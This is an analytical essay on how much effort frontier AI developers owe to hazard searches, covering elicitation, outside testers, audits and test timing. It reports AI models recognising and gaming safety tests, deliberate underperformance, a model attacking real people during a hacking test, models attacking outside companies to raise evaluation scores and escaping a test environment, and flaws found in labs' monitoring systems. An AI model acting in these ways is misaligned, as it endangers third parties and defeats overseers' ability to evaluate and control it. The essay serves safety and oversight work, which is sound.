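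How hard a developer should try to bring out a model's capabilities depends on the threat. For accidents, it is enough to test the model under ordinary use. For misuse, the developer should match the effort of the best-resourced misuser it can reasonably foresee, with a margin for falling prices and better methods. For harm an agent might do on the developer's own computers, the developer should test with its own best software and largest budgets, which may exceed anything a criminal has. The developer has reason to stop early if several kinds of effort have failed to raise the model's score, or if the score already calls for the strongest safeguards.

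### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A developer that matches a misuser's effort can see what that effort achieves only if the test tasks are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take 2,700 hours, and if the horizon kept doubling, the tasks would be too short to measure the best models within months.

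METR also added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is also a lower bound on what the model can do, and it is harder to raise because people have to read and judge every attempt. A developer that relies on a model's poor judgement as evidence of safety will have to pay experts to read many attempts.

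Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

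The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved differently in those cases, since a person might also suspect that an odd request was a test and still answer it normally. Anthropic's own investigation came closer to measuring an effect. In 43 per cent of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, it found signs inside the model that linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

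In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 3,000 conversations, only about 120 provide evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 2.5 per cent on the rate of bad behaviour, instead of the 0.1 per cent it would give if all 3,000 counted. The developer could run 75,000 conversations to get 3,000 useful ones, which would be cheap for short chats. But the 4 per cent that arouse no suspicion may be unusual, for example because they contain nothing likely to prompt bad behaviour.

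A developer should not dismiss a model's bad behaviour because the model guessed that it was being tested, though the developer should give less weight to good behaviour in the same circumstances. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

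Recognizing a test does less damage when the test measures ability. A hacking exercise is often obviously an exercise, but a model that tries its best will score the same whether or not it notices. The score is misleading if the model deliberately does badly. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good answers usually restored the ability. But the researchers had hidden the ability themselves and had good answers to train on. A developer may have no such answers for a task that no expert can do.

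Testers can also look for deliberate underperformance directly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. The method works only while a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and AISI's December tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

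When a model recognizes tests, this mainly increases the effort its developer owes in measuring its abilities. The developer should fine-tune the model on good answers where they are available and review the reasoning behind failures, which both cost little compared with developing the model. For tendencies, the developer should first make its tests more realistic, for example by using real conversations with an older model, as OpenAI did. If the model still suspects that most of these are tests, the developer owes fewer of them, as with any method that may be unable to reveal the hazard. It can't count the tests it no longer owes as evidence of safety, and it should spend more on other precautions, such as having people approve an agent's riskier actions.

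## Searching for unlisted hazards and the use of outside testers

Tests of a model's hacking skill, however thorough, reveal nothing about dangers that nobody has thought to measure. A search for unlisted dangers also has no clear end point, whereas testing against a list is finished once every item has a result. For people who don't know what to look for, HSE recommends involving many disciplines and sharing their thinking with others early. This advice is sound but hard to enforce, because no number of disciplines is obviously enough.

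A developer can still have a duty to search broadly, as long as the duty consists of steps that someone can check. An inspector could ask how many hours testers spent working without a set topic, which professions they came from, and what the developer did about each oddity they reported.

Hazards that other people find after release are also evidence of how well the developer searched. Suppose that a model has six serious hazards and that a competent search would have an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Such a search would miss at least one hazard about 74 per cent of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence that the search was inadequate. It would miss five or more only about once in 600 times. If the public finds five serious hazards that the developer missed, bad luck is unlikely to be the explanation.

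### Open-ended red-teaming and risk modelling

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with known risks. The developer goes through published lists, leaves out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and records its reasons for leaving it out.

Testers inside and outside the company then explore the model without keeping to predefined categories. They need a systematic method, relevant expertise, and enough time, resources and access. The developer should promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. All the testers' findings go through several stages of review, each more thorough than the last, so the developer puts serious effort only into those that pass the early checks.

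Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have assumed that its model could help a bioweapon maker only with what it learned in training. But a model that can read many scientific papers at once can learn from whatever the user supplies, so removing dangerous facts from the training data would no longer be enough. The developer could not have discovered this from any score on an existing biology test, because its mistake was about how the harm could happen.

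Risk modelling traces the steps by which a finding could lead to harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation work forwards from a first fault to its possible consequences, and backwards from an accident to its possible causes. For the model that can unmask anonymous writers, a developer might guess that 1,000 stalkers a year will try to use it, that it will comply with 30 per cent of them, that it will identify the right person in 20 per cent of those cases, and that one in ten correct identifications will lead to an attack. Those guesses give an estimate of six attacks a year. A safeguard that cut the compliance rate to 3 per cent would reduce the estimate to 0.6.

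Guesses like these may be badly wrong, but unlike a tester's note that the model is good at recognising writing styles, they give the developer an estimate of the risk to weigh against the cost of a safeguard, as Edwards requires.

### Hazards in the system around the model

Many companies' safety policies focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they are less systematic about how people connect the model to other things and who can use it. Structured hazard analysis can fill much of this gap.

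A team could use the structured what-if technique to look for hazards in an ordinary use of AI, such as an agent that pays a company's suppliers. The technique is a guided form of brainstorming that combines prompts such as "timing" and "amount" with "what if" questions. The team might ask what would happen if the same invoice arrived twice, if an email changed a supplier's bank details, or if the manager who approves large payments was on holiday and had passed the job to another AI agent.

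In failure mode and effects analysis, the team takes each part of the system in turn (the inbox, the model, the payment software and the manager) and records how it could fail, why, with what effect, and what would prevent it. The team could also start from a bad event, such as £200,000 going to a thief, and work back to its possible causes on a fishbone diagram, which has the event at the head and the causes along the bones. Most of the hazards these methods would find here don't depend on the model being especially capable, so a capability test would miss them.

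A frontier developer can't study every customer's payment system, but it can study the agents it sells and a few typical set-ups, then tell customers what it found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also warns that complicated interactions in general-purpose systems can make it hard to apply methods designed for bounded ones. One adaptation is to trace how each aspect of a model, such as its knowledge, its abilities or what its tools let it do, could lead to harm.

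Published lists of AI risks help a team avoid blind spots, but they take a long time to compile and may look more complete than they are. Many databases of past incidents are also incomplete because they depend on voluntary reports. They tend to contain the incidents that attracted attention, which aren't necessarily the most likely or the most harmful.

### How often searchers find a planted hazard

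In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find a hazard planted in a model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted the automated scoring system used in training would rate highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams that knew nothing of this objective had up to three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

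This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with less access. That team lacked both the model's internals and its training data, so the result doesn't show which it needed more.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger exercise in which one AI model investigated others. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then not to admit to it. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

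The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. This tool used another AI model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. A model that has learned to hide something when acting as an assistant may still reveal it this way.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The overall figure of 58 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on examples of it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which learned flattery partly from users' ratings, was arguably more like the models trained on examples.

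Each method also detects some behaviours better than others, which the average scores don't show. Petri is an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long conversations. The investigator's overall success rate was lower with Petri's transcripts (30.9 per cent) than without them. But with the transcripts it spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it relied on conversation alone. For a hidden behaviour about animal welfare, the counts were 37 with Petri and 60 without. A developer that kept only the method with the better average would be more likely to miss the excessive deference.

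Tools for examining a model's internals helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only sent text. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often underused its tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, so skilled people might get more out of the same access.

These rates help a developer interpret an audit that finds nothing. A developer might initially put the chance that its model has a hidden tendency at 10 per cent. If a method that detects such tendencies 58 per cent of the time then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. With a 31 per cent detection rate, it falls only to about 7 per cent. Repeating the run helps less than repeating this calculation would suggest, because the same tool fails repeatedly on some models.

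Real audits are harder than this test, in which the investigator knew there was something to find and could get nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty. In a real audit, the developer would not know which guess to believe, so it would have to follow up all ten. But 25,000 tokens from a small model cost well under a dollar, and a developer could afford thousands of longer runs with a better investigator. It could hardly call the cost of automated audits grossly disproportionate, though checking the results takes people's time.

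### What outsiders add to in-house work

Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so extra hours from them may add little. Suppose an in-house team finds six of ten hazards. A second in-house team with the same training and habits might find a fifth of the remaining four, or 0.8 on average, while outsiders with different habits might find two-fifths, or 1.6. If the outsiders found two-fifths of all hazards, they would find only four of the ten working alone, fewer than the first team's six, so a weaker team can still be the better addition.

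Outsiders also have different incentives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. She worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra thinks outsiders should form their own hypotheses about risk and look for new evidence. Much of the debate about outside evaluators concerns whether they can verify companies' claims, but she thinks most of those claims are too vague to verify.

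Some results support using outside testers. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. Finding these vulnerabilities so quickly suggests that the companies' own searches had gaps. It doesn't show how much the testers' independence contributed, because nobody gave an employee of either company the same three weeks for comparison.

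Independence probably mattered more in a disagreement about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. More hours of in-house work might have produced more data but no second opinion on what the data meant.

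### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive it. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. Other evaluators it works with, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

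OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, Transluce studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

| Testers | People and time | Access | Publication |
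|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Employee-like use of internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Subject to redaction |
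| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Subject to redaction, and nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing work on training runs | Models' internal workings | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's arrangement is better suited to finding unlisted hazards, because testers who must stay within an agreed scope can't follow an oddity that leads outside it. OpenAI's agreement with METR partly avoids this problem. The agreement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lets METR set its own priorities within the chosen training run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable"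 to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Conversations with staff are another difference. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help outsiders "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

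Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI declined. A rule like this could prevent the publication of mistaken gossip, but people searching for hazards especially want to hear from employees with worries that nobody has yet proved.

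Giving outside testers wide access doesn't guarantee that the public will see their evidence. METR's team at Anthropic worked roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

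Redactions make it harder for other people to judge whether the testers looked properly, and for other developers to learn from the result, though they do little to stop testers from finding a hazard and telling the developer about it. Transluce's agreement partly remedies this by giving the unredacted report to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that protects the public only if the committee acts on the report.

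### Objections to outside testing

Outside testers could leak secrets or become a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers can reduce the danger by having outsiders work on company premises with company equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If a thousand employees already have similar access, giving it to six outsiders is a small addition.

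OpenAI also vets Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Vetting is reasonable, but a developer could misuse it to keep out its most inconvenient critics, so developers should give a reason for each rejection.

Cost is a weak objection to outside testing at present. METR and Transluce accept no payment for this work, so the developer mainly pays for computing and its own staff's help. If METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had occupied one engineer full-time at $10,000 a week, that help would have cost $110,000, about as much as one team-week in the earlier search example. But donors are paying for much of the work, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. If such funding ended, developers would have to find a way to pay evaluators without making them dependent.

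A stronger objection is that expertise is scarce. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations could replace it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees and can work there only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with people from AI companies.

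Gyges is mainly concerned with whether METR can hold Anthropic to account, but social ties also affect the search for hazards. Evaluators who trained with a developer's staff and share an office with them may overlook the same hazards the staff do. Adding machine-learning specialists from the same circle would not fix that, but bringing in nurses, fraud investigators and people who work with stalking victims might. Such people are much less scarce than the specialists, though they would need someone to show them how to test a model. Teaching them is a better use of a few specialists than having the specialists do all the searching.

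Outsiders with little access may also find too little to justify the trouble. Section 6(6) of the 1974 Act lets a supplier rely on independent tests only where that is reasonable, and a week of chatting with a finished model would justify very little reliance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which nobody can examine from a chat window. Developers should respond by giving more access. They needn't always hand over the model, since the best tool in AuditBench only had to send unformatted text and read what came back. A developer could offer that to vetted testers at little cost.

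### When refusing outsiders makes a search too limited

A developer that admits no outside testers may still have searched enough. It could hire people from several professions for a month, have them report to a manager who gains nothing from the release, and test their skill by planting hazards for them to find. If they found as many as good outside testers do, refusing outsiders would have weakened the search only slightly.

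A developer that has done none of this needs a good reason for refusing. It would struggle to argue that access is impracticable, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the closer arrangements of October and November are too new to count as relevant good practice, and OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for them. Transluce plans to report its working conditions under a published standard for evaluators, which could help to establish a standard for these arrangements.

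If a developer misses a hazard, a critic must still show that outsiders would probably have found it. Advisers to stalking victims would very likely have noticed that a model could unmask anonymous writers, so excluding them would count against the developer. Outsiders also discovered emergent misalignment, but they did so by accident and through a publicly available service, so giving evaluators an office at OpenAI in 2024 would probably not have led to an earlier discovery.

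If a developer turns outside testers away because it fears what they would find, a court could treat it as having known of the hazard. Refusing to share employees' private messages is easier to defend, especially if testers can interview anyone they choose. If the developer refused both the messages and the interviews, testers would have to rely on it to tell them where to look.

A small developer whose model is weaker than others already in use might find no evaluator willing to spend time on it, and would then have little duty to arrange outside testing. A developer that publishes its model for download can't stop outsiders from testing it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models from the first half of 2025 in which the companies took no part. But evaluators who work without the company can't start until the model is released,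 and they can't see how the company trained it or uses it internally.

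## How much searching is owed before training, internal use and release

A developer learns the least from early searches for hazards, because there is little or nothing to test yet. But these searches come before any harm, and a company's own staff may use a model for months before its release. A developer that searches only in the weeks before release may therefore start too late.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

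Before training, a developer can only extrapolate from smaller models. The most reliable forecasts concern loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power:

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*

*C* is the amount of computation, and the developer fits *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of small models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing steadily worse on one test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

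In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always failed to add three-digit numbers, while the largest usually succeeded. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in 0.1 per cent of attempts (0.5¹⁰). At 70 per cent per step it succeeds in about 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent in about 35 per cent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which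 gave partial credit.

Their argument helps forecasters, who can measure the success rate per step in small models and work out when the whole task will become feasible. But a cyberattack with nine correct steps out of ten may achieve nothing, so the harm to the victim depends on complete successes, which still rise suddenly. Scoring also doesn't seem to explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

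Fine-tuning small models on a task can give earlier warning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues showed in 2024 that this makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases they could predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is useful to a developer planning its next model, but the developer must first choose the task, so no forecast of this kind would have led anyone to discover emergent misalignment.

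In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a safety threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is about as predictable as any property of a future model. But a developer could not tell from a predicted fall from 7.4 to 6.7 whether the model could help design a virus. Developers could sensibly use perplexity to decide when to search harder for hazards, but not as a substitute for searching.

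Developers' own experience also gives reason for caution. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The company's recent models have improved unevenly. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

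Forecasting takes little extra work, because developers already train small models to plan the large one. A developer should therefore forecast the abilities on its list and allow for large errors. It can stop training later if tests go badly, which limits how much it needs to find out in advance. However, it does need to know early about any precaution that takes months to build. A thief can copy a model as soon as it exists, so protection against theft must be ready before training starts.

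### Searching while the model trains

Once training starts, a developer can test saved checkpoints. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its safety policy from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective computation, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. A run on a fixed set of computers does half its computation in the second half of its time, so in a 90-day run the last two tests would be 45 days apart. With a test at every fourfold increase, the gap would be 67 days. Developers should therefore schedule tests by time as well as by computation. With weekly tests, a new ability would go unnoticed for three or four days on average, plus the time needed to run the test.

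A model can already do harm at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and had moved resources to safety.

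The attack happened during a test that was part of the hazard search. Thorough elicitation makes such accidents more likely, because testers remove a model's refusals, give it tools and prompt it to try hard. A developer should check that the model cannot get out of the test environment before trying to bring out its full abilities. If the developer can't contain the model well enough, it should postpone the most demanding tests and not treat the missing results as reassuring.

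OpenAI also missed a problem in training itself. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, its models had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company noticed only after the Hugging Face attack. A structured study of the training system would have examined what each model could read and write, and whether any other model could see what it wrote. Unless the channel was unusually well hidden, a small team could probably have found it within days, at very little cost compared with months of frontier training.

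### Internal use

A company's own staff can give a model much more power than customers can. The model may write the company's code, prepare training data for its successor and work on safety research. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which its staff were already using heavily, Anthropic described the danger that a model could tamper with the company's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. In its August report, the company argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through external use.

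Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, although its staff relied on the model heavily. If developers had to search for hazards only when preparing a release, they would never have to search one like this.

Some evidence about a model's abilities comes only from using it. According to METR, Anthropic's ordinary tests had become too easy to measure how well its models could work autonomously, so its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. People can answer such a survey only after they have worked with the model, so a developer cannot use it to justify giving them access. A developer can partly avoid this problem by first giving the model to a few people on isolated computers, with no access to the code or data for its next model.

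Waiting before internal use is usually cheaper than delaying a release. Suppose a new model would make 2,000 staff 10 per cent more productive than the old one, and each employee costs the company $10,000 a week. A week's wait then costs about $2 million, compared with $10 million in the earlier example of sales lost to a delayed release. Staff can also start with work that gives the model little access, which reduces the cost further.

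Company policies cover the period before release less consistently than release itself. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development only once a model reached its "Critical" threshold, although it called for suitable security at the lower "High" threshold. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.

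### How long testers have before release

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with only simple agent software. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

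Adding people can make up for some lost search time, but not all of it. In the earlier example, a team had a 5 per cent chance of finding an existing hazard in one week and a 73 per cent chance in 26 weeks. In theory, 26 teams could match that in one week. In practice, they would duplicate some of each other's work, and a tester who has spent two months with a model can follow up clues that nobody notices in the first few days.

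OpenAI's point about automation is stronger now than it was in 2025. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its public reward scheme combined. It compared an automated system with reward schemes that ran from April to September 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October. A developer with such a system can search for this kind of flaw much faster. But the comparison covered one known hazard, so it doesn't show that automation can replace two months of open-ended exploration.

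Developers also test some models less because they resemble earlier ones. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported a wide range of tests before release and concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. That conclusion is a good reason to do less new testing for dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to do less testing of the model's tendencies, given the discovery of emergent misalignment.

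OpenAI's November agreements give Transluce and Apollo Research much more time than some testers had with o3. But the agreed periods aren't tied to a particular release, so OpenAI could still release a model before the assessors have examined it.

### Learning from customers

After release, a developer can watch what happens when people use its model. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, a developer would need three million test conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Instead of running those tests, the developer of a product that handles 100 million conversations a day could offer the model to 1 per cent of users. It would have the same chance of seeing the fault within three days. On average, three users would have suffered the fault by then, compared with about 300 under a full release.

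A staged release costs less than most searches before release, and it shows how the model behaves in real conversations. It is a sensible substitute for much of the testing for problems like wrongly deleted files or rudeness. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because users complained quickly.

Monitoring can detect harm only in the conversations it covers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that affected 133 million exchanges. Contractors may be less likely than strangers to want a biological weapon, but the episode shows that a developer can run a monitoring system with a large gap in it for almost a year. Monitoring can also miss harms that leave no trace in the conversation, as when a stalker gets a correct name and has no reason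 to complain.

A staged release is the wrong way to look for a hazard if its first occurrence could be a catastrophe. Nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent after a terrorist has read them, however quickly the developer discovers the leak. Limiting access makes such an event less likely, but developers should also search thoroughly before release.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot withdraw it. Suppose a flaw causes $1 million of harm a week and users expose it after two weeks. A developer that still controls the model can fix it then, so finding the flaw before release would have saved only $2 million. If people keep using downloaded copies for two years, finding it before release would have saved $104 million, 52 times as much. In the earlier search formula, a loss 52 times larger adds ln(52) ÷ 0.05, or about 79 team-weeks,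 to the search before publication, if the smaller loss already justified some searching.

### When to search again

Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* specify when or how often the company will test its models. The older ones mostly based this on amounts of computing power and fixed periods, while some newer ones base it on important changes to the model or its use.

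| Policy | When it calls for a new assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective computation, and every three months | Superseded |
| OpenAI, 2023 | At every doubling of effective computation | Superseded |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After a sixfold increase in effective computation, and after three months of progress in fine-tuning | Superseded |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | After a fourfold increase in effective computation, or six months of accumulated improvements | Superseded |
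| Naver, 2024 | Every three months, and after a sixfold increase in performance | Current in December 2025 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | For new frontier models, substantially more capable agents, major changes in how people can use a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Current in December 2025 |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | In risk reports every three to six months | Version 3.4 in force since July 2026 |

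Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions of its policy between February and July 2026, so any such table soon goes out of date.

As progress speeds up, models improve more in any fixed number of months. At the pace METR measured, the best models' time horizons more than triple in six months, so a six-month interval that seemed cautious in 2023 may now be too long.

The search formula suggests which changes should reopen a search. In the earlier example, a developer with a disproportion factor of 10 stopped after 78 team-weeks. If it then connected the model to tools that made the possible loss ten times larger, it would have to search for about 46 more team-weeks. A sudden rise in the number of users also increases the possible loss. If researchers instead published a method that found the hazard twice as fast, the developer should search for about seven more team-weeks.

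OpenAI's list is better suited to such changes than a rule based only on computation, because opening a model to customer fine-tuning may require no further training by OpenAI. But the list relies heavily on words such as "significant", which a company in a hurry can interpret in its own favor. The safest approach is for the developer to search again after any listed change in the model or its use, and at least every three months even if it thinks nothing important has changed.

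### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The delay is mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will last at least six weeks, or possibly longer if progress is unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and the delay did not affect the models it already sold (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

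The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the rest of the company's research continues.

The estimate is about when dangerous models will arrive, and Lifland presents it as a view "from a capabilities delay perspective". The benefit of a search depends instead on what the developer learns and whether it acts differently as a result. Suppose that 100 people do safety work for six weeks and spend a quarter of those 600 person-weeks looking for hazards in teams of five. That makes 30 team-weeks of searching. With the find rate from the earlier example, they would have a 78 per cent chance of finding a hazard that exists. If there was a 1 per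 cent chance of a hazard that would cost $1 billion, the expected benefit would be about $7.8 million, whether the delay held back dangerous capabilities by two days or by two months.

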